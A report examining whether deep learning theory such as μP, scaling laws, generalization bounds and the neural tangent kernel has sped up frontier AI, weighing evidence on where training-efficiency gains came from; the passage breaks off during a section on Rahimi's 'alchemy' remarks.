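# Has deep learning theory sped up frontier AI capabilities?

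## What would count as theory speeding up frontier AI?

Deep learning theory uses mathematics to derive, from stated assumptions, how neural networks train or perform. Neural networks are the programs behind today's general AI models, and engineers found most of the methods for building them by trial and error. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) argues that such a theory is now emerging, but concedes that it still "plays little role in the day-to-day practice of deep learning".

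People usually cite μP (maximal update parametrization) and scaling laws as examples of theory speeding up frontier AI. μP is a theory of how to set learning rates as networks grow wider. Scaling laws are fitted formulas that developers use to divide a computing budget between a larger model and more data. If such work sped up frontier capabilities, meaning what the strongest general AI models of a given date can do, then researchers who pursue theory for safety have a reason for caution, because their results might also make stronger models arrive sooner.

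### The vocabulary of training

A neural network turns an input, such as a passage of text, into an output, such as a guess at the next word, by passing numbers through a series of layers. Each layer consists of simple units called neurons. The strength of each connection between neurons is an adjustable number called a weight or parameter. A network's width is the number of neurons in a layer, and its depth is the number of layers. Most current models follow a 2017 design called the Transformer, whose "attention" mechanism helps the network pick out the parts of the input that matter most.

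The loss is a number that measures how far the outputs miss their target. For a language model it is low when the model gave a high probability to the word that actually came next. Training lowers the loss in many small steps. In the simplest method, gradient descent, each step applies the rule

θ(t+1) = θ(t) − η∇L(θ(t))

where θ stands for all the parameters together, L for the loss, and ∇L for the gradient, the direction in which the loss rises fastest. The learning rate η sets the size of the step. With a very small η, training wastes computation; with a large one, the loss can oscillate or blow up. An optimizer is the full procedure for turning gradients into changes of the parameters, and the ones in current use, such as AdamW and Muon, are more elaborate than the rule above. Developers choose the learning rate, the width, the depth and the spread of the random starting weights before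 training begins. Such settings are hyperparameters.

According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a technical report from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, the company trained its larger model, V4-Pro, on 33 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), using Muon for most of the parameters and AdamW for the rest. The learning rate peaked at 2.0 × 10⁻⁴ and ended at a tenth of that. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes a later model trained on 45 trillion tokens. After a short warm-up, its learning rate stayed at 2.6 × 10⁻⁴ for the first 28 trillion tokens, then fell to a tenth of that. Few developers could afford to repeat a run this long to compare learning rates, so they have to get the rate from a derivation, a fitted curve, or experiments on much smaller models.

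Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations in a training run. A common approximation for Transformers is C = 6ND, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens, so a model with 10 billion parameters trained on 1 trillion tokens needs about 6 × 10²² operations. Developers spend some compute on pretraining, in which the model learns from a huge and varied body of data, and some on post-training, in which they refine it for particular uses, for example by rewarding good answers. In the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) found that since January 2025 improvements had come increasingly from post-training and from extra computation when the model is used. μP and the best-known scaling laws mainly concern pretraining, so even a large gain from them accounts for only part of the rise in capabilities.

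### Deriving, measuring and trying

The rule for setting a network's starting weights is a good example of a derivation, because it can be worked out without training a network. A neuron adds up signals from n neurons in the previous layer, each multiplied by a random weight. If the weights are independent, with mean zero and standard deviation σ, and the signals are about 1 in size, the sum has a standard deviation of about σ√n, because the variances of independent terms add. If σ stays fixed as the network gets wider, the signal grows at every layer until it explodes, and if σ shrinks too quickly, the signal dies out. To keep the signal steady, σ must fall in proportion to 1/√n.

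Scaling laws come from measurement. Researchers train models with different amounts of compute and plot the loss. Once they subtract a floor that no model can get below, the points lie close to a power law, so each tenfold increase in compute cuts the remaining loss by about the same proportion. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) reports a fitted exponent of 0.093 for small modern Transformers, which means a cut of about 19 per cent per tenfold increase. According to Simon and colleagues, no theory can yet predict the exponent reliably in realistic settings.

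Much of the design of current models came from experiment rather than theory. Shazeer (2020), in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, replaced one part of the Transformer with "gated" versions, in which one set of numbers multiplies another to control how much of it passes through. With the basic gated layer, the average score on SuperGLUE, a collection of language-understanding tests, rose from 72.76 to 73.95. Shazeer offered no explanation and attributed the success to "divine benevolence". A year later, *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?* (2021) compared many proposed changes. In models of 223 million parameters, one gated variant lowered the final loss from 1.865 to 1.807, while a different substitution, SeLU, raised it to 1.967. An engineer can use such results to choose a design without knowing why it works better. According to *The Devil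 is in the Condition Numbers* (2026), the reasons for the success of gated layers are still poorly understood.

These activities overlap, sometimes within a single finding. When researchers train a network by plain gradient descent on the whole dataset at every step, the sharpness of the loss (its curvature in the steepest direction) tends to rise to about 2/η, where η is the learning rate, and then hover there. Part of this measured regularity has a short derivation. On a bowl-shaped loss with curvature λ, each step multiplies the distance from the bottom by 1 − ηλ. Once λ passes 2/η, this factor exceeds one in absolute value, so each step overshoots by more than the last. Researchers still lack a quantitative explanation of why the sharpness rises in realistic networks.

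Any verdict on theory's contribution therefore depends on what counts as theory. A narrow definition includes only derivations. A broad one also includes fitted laws, such as scaling laws. Neither includes the bare comparison of variants. Simon and colleagues list scaling laws and the transfer of settings from small to large models as ways theory has already helped practice. That is correct under the broad definition, but only the transfer of settings counts under the narrow one. The narrow definition isolates what mathematics added to experiment. The broad one is better for assessing risk, because a formula that saves a developer half a training run does so whether it was derived or fitted. This report judges each case below under both definitions.

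### Compute-equivalent gain

Improvements are measured in units that can't be compared directly, such as points on a test or reductions in loss. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, proposed converting them into training compute. They measure how well a model performs with compute C and the improvement, then estimate the larger amount C′ that the same kind of model would need to perform equally well without the improvement. The compute-equivalent gain is C′/C. In their toy example, the unimproved model needs five times the compute, so the gain is 5.

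Gundlach and colleagues define the gain more generally. They compare an old training method A with a new one A′, where "method" includes everything except the amount of compute. If A′ with compute C/f(C) matches the performance of A with compute C, the gain at C is f(C). For example, if A reaches a certain loss after 10²⁴ operations and A′ reaches the same loss after 4 × 10²³, the gain is 2.5 and the developer saves 60 per cent of the compute. In general the saving is 1 − 1/f, so a gain of 1.2 saves about 17 per cent and a gain of 10 saves 90 per cent.

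Writing the gain as a function of compute matters because many gains are not constant. When Gundlach and colleagues compared a modern Transformer with an LSTM, the type of network that dominated language modelling before it, the Transformer's gain was 7.9 at a modest level of performance and 29 at a better one. In *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025) call such advances compute-dependent, and their definition can include methods that make small models worse and improve only large ones. When the gain varies, it also matters which compute budget C refers to. Davidson and colleagues use the improved model's budget, while Gundlach and colleagues use the old method's, and the two approaches give the same answer only if f is constant.

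The choice of baseline can also decide the result. Gundlach and colleagues considered a series of increasingly large mixture-of-experts Transformers, which use only part of the network for each token. The gain from these models grows by about 63 per cent a year when measured against LSTMs, but stays at a factor of 2 when measured against ordinary Transformers. The gains from separate improvements also can't simply be multiplied together. In one comparison with an LSTM, multiplying them predicted a 21.7-fold gain, but the actual gain was 7.9-fold.

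The gain also depends on the task. Davidson and colleagues estimated that training a model to follow instructions improved its results on instruction-following tests by more than a 3,900-fold increase in compute would, but did not improve its results on many other language tests. This scale barely captures some valuable changes, such as methods that keep training stable or that shorten the time a run takes without reducing the number of operations. A rule that spares developers a search for the right learning rate saves compute in the test runs before the main one, so the saving is counted only if C includes those runs.

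### Four tests for a claimed contribution

A claim that some piece of theory sped up frontier AI has to answer four questions.

1. Precedence: did the theory come before the practice?
2. Use: did frontier developers apply the result?
3. Size: how large was the gain at the scale where they applied it?
4. Replaceability: would someone have found it soon anyway?

Gated layers fail the precedence test, at least for their introduction into the Transformer, because theory did not come first. A later explanation may be good science and may help with the next design, but it cannot have caused the first one. Many cases are less clear because a derivation supplies the form of a rule and experiments supply its constants. In those cases, we need to establish how much of the benefit engineers could have gotten from the experiments alone.

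It is hard to establish whether a developer used a theoretical result. A learning rate of 2.0 × 10⁻⁴ in a technical report could have come from a derived rule, a law fitted to experiments or a search over many values. The best evidence is the developer's own account of how it chose the number, followed by published code or configuration files. A general impression that "everyone does this" is weak evidence. Gundlach and colleagues faced this problem when they estimated the gain from newer advice on dividing compute between model size and data. For many models, outsiders do not know which recipe the developers followed, so the researchers warn that their estimate "does not provide causal evidence".

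Researchers outside the frontier labs mostly have to estimate the size of a gain by extrapolating from small models. Gundlach and colleagues ran their scaling experiments on Transformers of about 1.6 to 29 million parameters, thousands of times smaller than frontier models. Extrapolating is safe if the gain is the same at every scale, but if it changes with scale, a small error in a fitted exponent becomes a large error in the estimated gain.

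Judging whether theory was replaceable requires comparing the actual world with one that has the same engineers, chips and money but lacks the theoretical work. Removing one paper isn't enough, because another theorist may have been only a few months behind. Trial and error is a strong alternative to theory when trials take little compute, as with gated layers, which anyone could test in a small model. It is plausibly weakest where small trials are misleading. A method whose benefit grows with compute can look unremarkable at the sizes people are able to test, so a derivation that predicts its effect at larger sizes is worth more.

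Whether a contribution was material depends on both how large it was and when it came. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) estimates that effective training compute in pretraining, which combines more computation with better algorithms, grows more than tenfold a year. At that rate, a one-off doubling of efficiency equals less than four months of progress. It could still be decisive for a company that alone had it in a given year, but it would make almost no difference if engineers were about to find it themselves. A claim that theory doubled efficiency is therefore incomplete without the scale, the starting date, and how long the field would otherwise have gone without the improvement.

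The evidence on all four points is limited because the people who know most work inside companies. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, writes of "compute multipliers". With a multiplier of 2, a developer gets the same score on a coding task for $5 million instead of $10 million. His term is somewhat broader than compute-equivalent gain because it includes ways of running a model more efficiently on its hardware. He says every frontier company regularly finds many of these multipliers, often about 1.2, sometimes about 2 and occasionally about 10. Companies have a commercial reason to keep the good ones secret, and Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that their accounting may miss innovations that are little known or under-represented in the literature.

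Secrecy can bias the published record in either direction. The record understates theory's contribution if a laboratory used a theorem without disclosing it, and overstates it if the laboratory's engineers found the same rule by trial and error before a theorist published it. The problem is worst for training settings. When a company releases a model's weights, outsiders can see its architecture, including any gated layers, but not how the company chose the learning rate. A lack of public evidence that a laboratory used a learning-rate theory is therefore only weak evidence that it didn't.

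## Where have the gains in training efficiency come from?

In *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues made the best-known estimate of the total gain. They gathered data on hundreds of published language models and fitted a formula in which methods improve steadily over time. They concluded that methods became about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. The estimate doesn't break the gain down by cause, so it can't show how much came from theory and how much from trial and error.

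The total is uncertain. Parker Whitfill argued in 2025 that large budgets and efficient methods tend to occur in the same models, and that correcting for this might lower the estimate by about an order of magnitude. Anson Ho called this "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal" of his own work in *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a newsletter post from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) reports that estimates of the yearly rate still differ by an order of magnitude between sources.

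### Taking a Transformer apart

Gundlach and colleagues tried to account for the 22,000-fold gain with ablations, experiments that remove or revert one component to measure what it contributes. They trained a Transformer with 3.6 million parameters, changed one component at a time, and retuned the learning rate for each version. Then they compared how much compute each version needed to bring the loss down to 5.3, the lowest value they could all reach.

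An activation function turns a neuron's summed input into its output. Position encodings give the network the order of the tokens. Normalization rescales the signals inside the network to a standard size, and engineers can place it before or after each block of layers.

| Older choice | Newer choice | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|---|
| GeLU activation | SwiGLU, a gated activation | 1.17 |
| Sinusoidal position encoding | Rotary position encoding | 1.44 |
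| Normalization after each block | Normalization before each block | 1.87 |
| LayerNorm | RMSNorm, a simpler formula | 1.09 |
| Plain gradient descent with momentum | AdamW optimizer | 1.67 |
| Other learning-rate schedules | Cosine schedule | under 1.05 |

The gains are even smaller in combination. When the researchers reverted the activation, normalization, position encoding and schedule together, the newer version was only 1.33 times as efficient as the reverted one, compared with the 3.55 times they would expect from multiplying the separate results. They compare reverting a single component to putting a Model T engine into a modern car, where it would run worse than it did in the Model T because the other parts no longer suit it. An ablation may therefore measure this mismatch as well as the component's value.

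The 7.9-fold gain described earlier is the combined effect of all the tested changes, including the Transformer itself, compared with an LSTM. The researchers then multiplied this gain by published estimates for improvements they couldn't test: 2 for mixture-of-experts, 3 for better data and 1.6 for better tokenizers, the programs that cut text into tokens. The total is about 76-fold, which leaves a factor of 290 unexplained.

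### Gains that grow with compute

The gap would close if some improvements were worth more in large models than in small ones. To find out, Gundlach and colleagues trained three families of models at increasing sizes: a modern Transformer, an early-style Transformer with the four older components, and an LSTM. In each family the loss L followed a power law in compute C:

L − 1.9 = A·C^(−α)

Here 1.9 is the loss floor and A is a constant for each family. The exponent α was 0.093 for the modern Transformer, 0.089 for the early-style one and 0.067 for the LSTM. The two Transformers improve at nearly the same rate, so the changes made since 2017 give roughly the same modest gain at every size tested. The LSTM improves more slowly and falls further behind as compute grows. If an early-style Transformer reaches a certain loss with compute C, the LSTM needs compute proportional to C^(0.089/0.067),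 or about C^1.33, to match it. The Transformer's advantage, the ratio of the two amounts, therefore grows as C^0.33, roughly doubling with every tenfold increase in C.

The researchers extrapolated these curves to 1.3 × 10²² operations, the budget they take as typical of notable models in 2023. At that budget they could account for a 3,360-fold gain in total, the product of the factors in the table below. Because the factors multiply, each one's share of the gain is its logarithm divided by the logarithm of the total. The Transformer's share is ln 352 / ln 3,360, or 0.72.

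| Source of the gain | Factor | Share of the logarithmic gain |
|---|---|---|
| From LSTM to early Transformer | 352 | 72% |
| Rebalancing of model size and data | 3.7 | 16% |
| Mixture-of-experts and the smaller changes | 2.6 | 12% |

The second row comes from a calculation rather than from training runs. It assumes that developers first divided their compute according to a scaling law published in 2020 and then switched to a corrected one from 2022. The remaining factor of 6.5 in the estimate of 22,000 could come from data, tokenizers, many small improvements, or error in the extrapolation.

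Progress looks much slower if compute stays small. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that with 10¹⁶ operations, algorithms gave only about a 20-fold gain, less than the 32-fold gain in hardware that Moore's law implies over ten years. In this account, much of the seemingly steady progress came from a single invention, the Transformer, which became more valuable each year as developers spent more on training.

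### How far to trust the decomposition

The main weakness is that the 2023 figures extrapolate some five orders of magnitude beyond the largest LSTM runs, which used about 10¹⁷ operations. When the researchers changed the gap between the LSTM's and the Transformer's exponents by 25 per cent in either direction, keeping the measured loss at 10¹⁶ operations fixed, the estimated total gain ranged from 485-fold to 35,860-fold. A cruder version of the same check gave a range from 17-fold to 2.16 million-fold. The switch to Transformers and the rebalancing still made up most of the gain in every version, so their importance is better established than the size of their effects.

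The comparison may also have been unfair to the LSTM. Researchers have spent years learning how to scale Transformers and have published very little on scaling LSTMs. Gundlach and colleagues found that switching off dropout, a technique that randomly disables neurons during training, lowered the loss of one small LSTM from 6.5 to 5.9. Further tuning might narrow the gap with Transformers, as it did for plain gradient descent, which seemed clearly inferior to Adam-type optimizers for training Transformers until other researchers found settings that made the difference small. All the scaling runs also used passages of 128 tokens, far shorter than the documents that current models handle.

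The research organisation Forethought raises a different objection in *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026). It argues that the factor of 2 for mixture-of-experts is too low because the gain from this design also grows with compute. The post cites one study that estimated a 7-fold gain at 10²² operations and another that estimated a 20-fold gain at 10²⁰. Replacing 2 with 7 would raise the total from 3,360 to about 11,800 and cut the Transformer's share from 72 to about 63 per cent. This would change the proportions but strengthen the general claim that the largest gains depend on scale. It is hard to confirm this independently from records of past models. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) used such records to estimate yearly gains of around 4-fold to 5-fold, but had too few data to test whether the rate depends on compute.

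Gundlach and colleagues also did not experiment with training data. Patel and Han (2026) did in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, where they paired published model recipes from 2019 to 2025 with public datasets from the same years. They trained models from these combinations with up to 10¹⁹ operations and scored them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Switching from the 2019 dataset to the 2025 one gave a 12-fold gain, while the same switch in recipes gave a 3.7-fold gain. Both recipes were Transformers, so the result fits the finding that changes to the model after 2017 added little at small scale.

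The advantage of better data may not carry over to frontier models. Patel and Han point out that a small model has little capacity and gains a lot from carefully chosen text, whereas a large one may do better with more text of lower average quality. The gains from better data also owe much to experiment. The makers of the newest dataset in the study built it using a classifier they had trained to predict which text would improve a model's performance.

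The decomposition stops in 2023 and covers only pretraining, so it leaves out recent gains from reinforcement learning. Architectures have also kept changing since then. *From BERT to Frontier Agents* (Kaliaperumal, 2026) reports that the Chinese developer Moonshot credits architectural changes in its Kimi K3 model with a 2.5-fold gain in scaling efficiency.

### How engineers found the largest improvements

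Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues introduced the Transformer in *Attention Is All You Need* (2017) as a system for translation. Their main reason was speed. An LSTM reads a passage one token at a time, so a passage of n tokens takes n steps that a computer can't carry out in parallel. Attention compares all the tokens with each other at once. By their count, a layer of attention takes on the order of n²d operations, where d is the width of the layer, and a recurrent layer such as an LSTM's takes on the order of nd², so attention takes fewer operations when the passage is shorter than the layer is wide.

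"Attention Is All You Need" gave one reason related to learning for replacing recurrence with attention. In a recurrent network, a signal between two distant words has to pass through every step between them, while attention connects them directly. To support shorter paths, the paper cited earlier mathematical work that had shown how gradients fade over long chains of steps. Theory therefore had some part in the reasoning, but nobody derived the Transformer from it, and the paper did not predict that the advantage over LSTMs would grow with compute.

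A short derivation also helped with a detail of the transformer's design. Attention scores the match between two tokens by multiplying two lists of k numbers pairwise and adding up the products. If the numbers are independent with mean zero and variance one, the score has variance k, by the same reasoning used to set a network's starting weights. "Attention Is All You Need" suggests that large scores may make the gradients vanish, and divides each score by √k to counteract this.

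"Attention Is All You Need" settled most other design choices by experiment, varying the number of attention "heads" (attention calculations that run in parallel), the size of the lists, the size of the model, the amount of dropout and the position encoding. With a single head, the translation score was 0.9 points lower than with the best setting, and too many heads also lowered it. Replacing the sinusoidal position encoding with a learned one made almost no difference.

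Shazeer's work on gated activations three years later was closer to pure trial and error, and he offered no explanation for the results. He tried several gated versions of the same layer, making each a third narrower to offset the parameters and computation added by the extra weights. The 1.17-fold gain in the later ablation suggests he had found a small but real improvement.

Mixture-of-experts is a way to add parameters to a network without a proportional increase in computation. More parameters let a network absorb more information, but an ordinary network uses all of them to process every token. Researchers had proposed in the early 1990s that a network could consist of specialists, or "experts", with a "gate" to choose among them. In *Outrageously Large Neural Networks* (2017), Shazeer, Mirhoseini and colleagues placed up to thousands of these experts between LSTM layers and used only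 a few at a time. In their experiments, the gate kept choosing the same few experts, so they added a penalty for uneven use.

Engineers changed the placement of normalization before researchers explained why it helped. The 2017 Transformer normalized signals after each block, and OpenAI moved the step to before each block in GPT-2 in 2019. In 2020, a theoretical analysis by Xiong and colleagues found that normalizing after each block makes the gradients near the output large at the start of training, which makes a high learning rate risky. This gave engineers a better reason to keep the change.

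### Testing a change on small models

Engineers usually start testing a new component on models small enough to train many times. They train versions with and without the new component at several sizes, tune the learning rate for both, and plot loss against compute. If the new version reaches the same loss with less compute, and the advantage holds as the models grow, they run a larger test.

How much a change to a model improves training efficiency depends on what it is compared with. *Attention Latent Feedback* (2026) describes a change that reuses computation from one token's position when the model processes the next. It adds about 25 per cent to the compute used in training. At a fixed model size, the ordinary model needed about 38 per cent more tokens to reach the same loss, so the change improved efficiency by a factor of 1.10 after accounting for the extra compute. But a developer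 who can enlarge the model could do about equally well by using the additional 25 per cent to train a bigger ordinary one.

Small tests can also mislead about large models. Epoch AI quotes Alex Paino, who helped pretrain OpenAI's GPT-4.5, as saying that many innovations "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale." Small tests can miss methods whose benefit grows with compute, but Forethought argues that these methods become more obvious as budgets rise. Even a badly built Transformer would now beat an LSTM by a wide margin, so an engineer would need little insight to notice its value.

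### Compute against methods of every kind

Trial and error may have produced most improvements in method and still have contributed less to frontier models than spending did. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, compared 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They used scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, and fitted the equation

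ln(y/(1 − y)) = β₀ + β·log₁₀C + period + developer + remainder

where y is the score as a fraction, adjusted for guessing, and C is training compute. The period term captures improvements that all developers share. The developer term captures a company's lasting advantage, or "secret sauce", which can include private data as well as better algorithms. A tenfold increase in compute raised the left-hand side by 0.79. Models from the last period scored 0.69 higher than models from the first with the same compute, which is equivalent to 10^(0.69/0.79), or about 7.5 times as much compute.

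At the frontier, compute grew far more than that. The best model in the first period was Meta's Llama 2 70B, with an adjusted score of 30.2 per cent. The best in the last period was GPT-4.5, which scored 84.6 per cent and used roughly 5,000 times as much training compute. On the equation's scale, the score rose by 2.5. Extra compute added 2.9, shared progress 0.7 and the difference between the companies 0.3, but GPT-4.5 was inefficient by its developer's standards, which subtracted 1.3. Overall, Mertens and colleagues attribute 80 to 90 per cent of performance differences at the frontier to compute.

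Methods mattered more among smaller models. The compute that major developers needed to reach a score of about 15 per cent fell 50-fold over the period. Even within a single company, models at the 10th percentile of efficiency would have needed 41 times more compute to match models at the 90th percentile.

These results depend on outside estimates of compute for the large proprietary models, although compute remained the main driver when the researchers left those estimates out. They also excluded reasoning models, which do extra computation before they answer. The equation has only one slope for compute, so if a method makes additional compute more productive, the benefit counts as an effect of compute. Because the Transformer was already standard by 2022, these data would not show its growing advantage over the LSTM. The finding that compute drives the frontier is therefore compatible with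 the finding that one architecture made additional compute more productive.

Methods seem to play a larger role when progress is measured by how much time models save people at work. *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025) timed people on consulting, data-analysis and management tasks using different models. It attributes 56 per cent of the reduction in time to training compute and 44 per cent to everything else, including better software and users' learning.

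### What remains for theory

If methods of every kind explain only 10 to 20 per cent of frontier performance, theory can explain at most part of that. But theory's share is a poor guide to whether it sped up AI. The share falls whenever developers increase their spending faster than they improve their methods, even if the improvements are as large as before. A 7.5-fold efficiency gain still lets a developer do for $100 million what would otherwise cost $750 million.

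In the decomposition by Gundlach and colleagues, little of the gain comes from theory in the narrow sense. The Transformer came mainly from engineering arguments and experiments, with some help from earlier mathematics. The smaller changes came mostly from trying alternatives. Rebalancing model size and data accounts for 16 per cent of the logarithmic gain. It came from fitted scaling laws and counts as theory only under the broad definition.

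These experiments would also show no gain from a theory that supplies a good learning rate for a model too large to tune. Gundlach and colleagues tried eight learning rates at each of 11 widths for every architecture, then fitted a curve to the best ones. Patel and Han ran similar searches. Every method thus received a well-chosen learning rate, at sizes where finding one takes little compute. Evidence for or against μP therefore has to come from large training runs. Patel and Han suggest that model research was valuable mainly because it made larger budgets usable, for instance by preventing gradients from exploding in long runs.

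## Why has most deep learning theory not guided practice?

Engineers found most improvements without using theory, although mathematicians and computer scientists have studied the theory of neural networks since the middle of the last century. The histories of generalization bounds, the neural tangent kernel and batch normalization help explain why so little of this work reached the people training large models.

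### Generalization bounds and random labels

A model generalizes if it does well on data it did not see in training. Researchers tried to guarantee this in advance using statistical learning theory, long the dominant theory of machine learning. Its central results are upper bounds on the gap between a model's error on its training data and its error on new data from the same source. These bounds weaken as the model becomes able to represent more functions, because a rich enough set of functions will contain one that fits the training data by luck.

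The simplest version has a short derivation. Suppose training picks one function from a finite set H, using n independent examples. For a single function fixed in advance, the probability that its training error falls more than ε below its true error is at most e^(−2nε²), a standard result called Hoeffding's inequality. Over all |H| functions, the probability that any of them is this misleading is at most |H|e^(−2nε²). Setting this equal to a small number δ and solving for ε shows that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every function in H satisfies

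test error ≤ training error + √((ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / 2n)

This formula is useless for neural networks. In *Understanding Deep Learning Requires Rethinking Generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2017) tested image-recognition networks with between 24 and 179 parameters per training example, including a version of a design called Inception with 33. If each parameter takes 32 bits, a network with p parameters can represent at most 2^(32p) functions, so ln|H| is about 22p. For the Inception network, p = 33n, so the square root comes to about 19, which allows an error rate of 1,900 per cent. Even at one bit per parameter, the formula would allow more than 300 per cent.

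Theorists had long known of this gap; *On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning* (2022) cites work on it from 1996. Many hoped that training reaches only a small, simple part of the set, and that the right measure of simplicity would give a useful bound. Some measured the size of the weights rather than their number. Others calculated how much the trained network could change if one training example were removed.

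The random-label experiment, which Zhang and colleagues first published in 2016, undercut this hope. They took CIFAR10, a standard collection of small images in ten classes, and replaced every label with a random one, which left no pattern to learn. They then trained the same networks with the same settings as for the true labels. The networks fitted the random labels perfectly, but on new images they were wrong 90 per cent of the time, no better than guessing. When the researchers randomized only some of the labels, the networks still fitted all of them, and the test error rose towards 90 per cent as the random share grew. The networks could also fit images of pure noise. On ImageNet, a much larger collection, an Inception network learned about 95 per cent of the random labels. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) points out that in most cases the networks still fitted the random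 data extremely well when the researchers used standard techniques for discouraging such memorization.

With random labels, the gap between training and test error was 90 percentage points. A bound that depends only on the network and the training method must therefore be at least 90 points for the true labels too, although the actual gap there was small. Since the network and the method were the same in both cases, any explanation of the difference must involve the data.

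The experiment did not rule out bounds that take account of the data or the trained weights. Theorists have since proved many of these without settling the matter. Zhang and colleagues republished their paper in 2021 as *Understanding Deep Learning (Still) Requires Rethinking Generalization*. Matus Telgarsky, a theorist at New York University, helped prove one of the best-known newer bounds in 2017. He still listed making it reasonably tight as an open problem in slides for a 2024 talk, *Open problems in LLM Theory, DL theory, and the theory of theory*. He added that the difficulties are worse for language models, because their training examples are never independent draws from one source and the models have even more parameters.

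A tight bound might not have helped engineers much, because they can estimate a network's error by testing it. If they test one finished network on 10,000 images they had set aside, Hoeffding's inequality implies with 95 per cent confidence that its true error is at most about 1.2 percentage points above the measured error. This holds for any number of parameters, because the network was fixed before the test. Engineers might get ideas for a better network from a bound, but they don't need one to check that the network is better.

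### The neural tangent kernel

Another group of theorists tried to describe training itself by studying the limit in which each layer of a network has infinitely many neurons. In 2018 Arthur Jacot and colleagues showed that training in one version of this limit follows equations that can be solved. The solution depends on a quantity they called the neural tangent kernel.

A network with one hidden layer of N neurons is enough to see why. Its output is

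f(x) = (1/√N) Σ aᵢσ(wᵢ·x)

where wᵢ holds the incoming weights of neuron i, aᵢ is its outgoing weight and σ is the activation function. The factor 1/√N keeps the output steady at the start, for the same reason that random starting weights must shrink as a network widens. It also appears in the gradient, so training moves each neuron's weights by only about 1/√N. That changes the neuron's contribution to the output by about 1/√N × 1/√N, or 1/N. But there are N neurons, and their small changes add up to a change of about 1 in the output. The network can thus fit its training data while each neuron stays almost as it began.

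If the weights barely move, a straight-line approximation around the starting weights θ₀ is accurate throughout training:

f(x; θ) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + ∇f(x; θ₀)·(θ − θ₀)

The kernel, K(x, x′) = ∇f(x; θ₀)·∇f(x′; θ₀), measures how much a training step on the example x′ changes the output for x. Because the kernel stays fixed, training reduces to a form of linear regression, which mathematicians understand thoroughly. Theorists could therefore prove that training converges and accurately predict the test error of networks in this regime.

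The approximation leaves out feature learning. A feature is a pattern in the input that a neuron responds to, such as an edge in an image. In the kernel limit, the hidden neurons keep responding to whatever patterns their random starting weights picked out. Real networks adapt their features to the data, which is much of why they are useful. Kernel theory therefore tends to overestimate how many examples a real network needs, and researchers have found that small ordinary networks outperform the kernels that are supposed to describe them.

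How much a network's weights move during training depends on the scale of its output as well as its width. Simon and colleagues reproduced a 2019 experiment in which a network of 200 neurons learned to imitate one with three. When they multiplied the larger network's output by 0.1, its weights grew and lined up with those of the smaller network. When they multiplied it by 30, the loss still fell but the weights hardly moved. Theorists call the first kind of training "rich" and the second "lazy". The neural tangent kernel correctly describes lazy training, but practitioners need rich training.

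The 2021 book *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory* offers a way to correct the infinite-width picture by adding the interactions between neurons that the limit leaves out. It concludes that a network's ability to learn features grows with the ratio of its depth to its width. Announcing the book, Facebook AI (2021) predicted that designers would be able to choose the best hyperparameters "without any training". But the book mostly covers the simplest kind of network, and five years later Simon and colleagues still listed understanding and eliminating all hyperparameters as an open problem.

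The kernel was still useful to other theorists. They changed the factor 1/√N to 1/N and raised the learning rate to match, which gave a limit where the amount each neuron's weights move does not shrink with width, so features do change. This "mean-field" limit is one of the ideas that led to μP.

### Batch normalization

With batch normalization, engineers had the method first and a reason that may have been wrong. Sergey Ioffe and Christian Szegedy of Google introduced it in 2015. At each training step, a network processes a small batch of examples. For each neuron, batch normalization takes the mean m and standard deviation s of its signal z over the batch, and replaces z with

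γ(z − m)/s + β

where γ and β are learned during training. Networks with this step trained faster and tolerated a wider range of learning rates, and it soon became a default in most designs.

The stated reason for using batch normalization was to reduce "internal covariate shift". Each layer learns from the output of the layer before it, which is also changing during training, so later layers have to keep adjusting. Normalizing each layer's inputs was supposed to keep them stable.

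Three years later, Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues tested this explanation in *How Does Batch Normalization Help Optimization?* (2018). They measured the shift by comparing a layer's gradient before and after an update to the layers below it, since the two gradients would differ if the update had disturbed the layer's inputs. Batch normalization often made the difference larger. In networks without activation functions, the unnormalized version showed almost no shift, while in the normalized version the two gradients were nearly uncorrelated. The normalized networks still trained better.

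They proposed instead that batch normalization makes the loss smoother. The gradient at one point then better predicts the loss nearby, so the optimizer can take larger steps. They proved that batch normalization has this effect under certain conditions. Other forms of normalization smoothed the loss as much or more.

Their measurement is only one way to make "internal covariate shift" precise, and a different definition might support part of the original account. The dispute made little difference to engineers, who had adopted batch normalization for its results and kept using it after researchers challenged the explanation. The original explanation may well have helped inspire the method, in which case a mistaken idea about training led to a real improvement.

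### The exchange between Rahimi and LeCun

Ali Rahimi, a researcher at Google, made the gap between practice and understanding a public issue in December 2017. He and Ben Recht, who also co-wrote the random-label paper, had won an award at NIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, for earlier work on kernel methods. In his acceptance speech, Rahimi said that "machine learning has become alchemy" (Synced, 2017). According to the blog post *Looking for car keys under the streetlight* (2018), he meant that the field increasingly relied on tricks that worked but that nobody understood well. The post adds that alchemists also made many practical discoveries.

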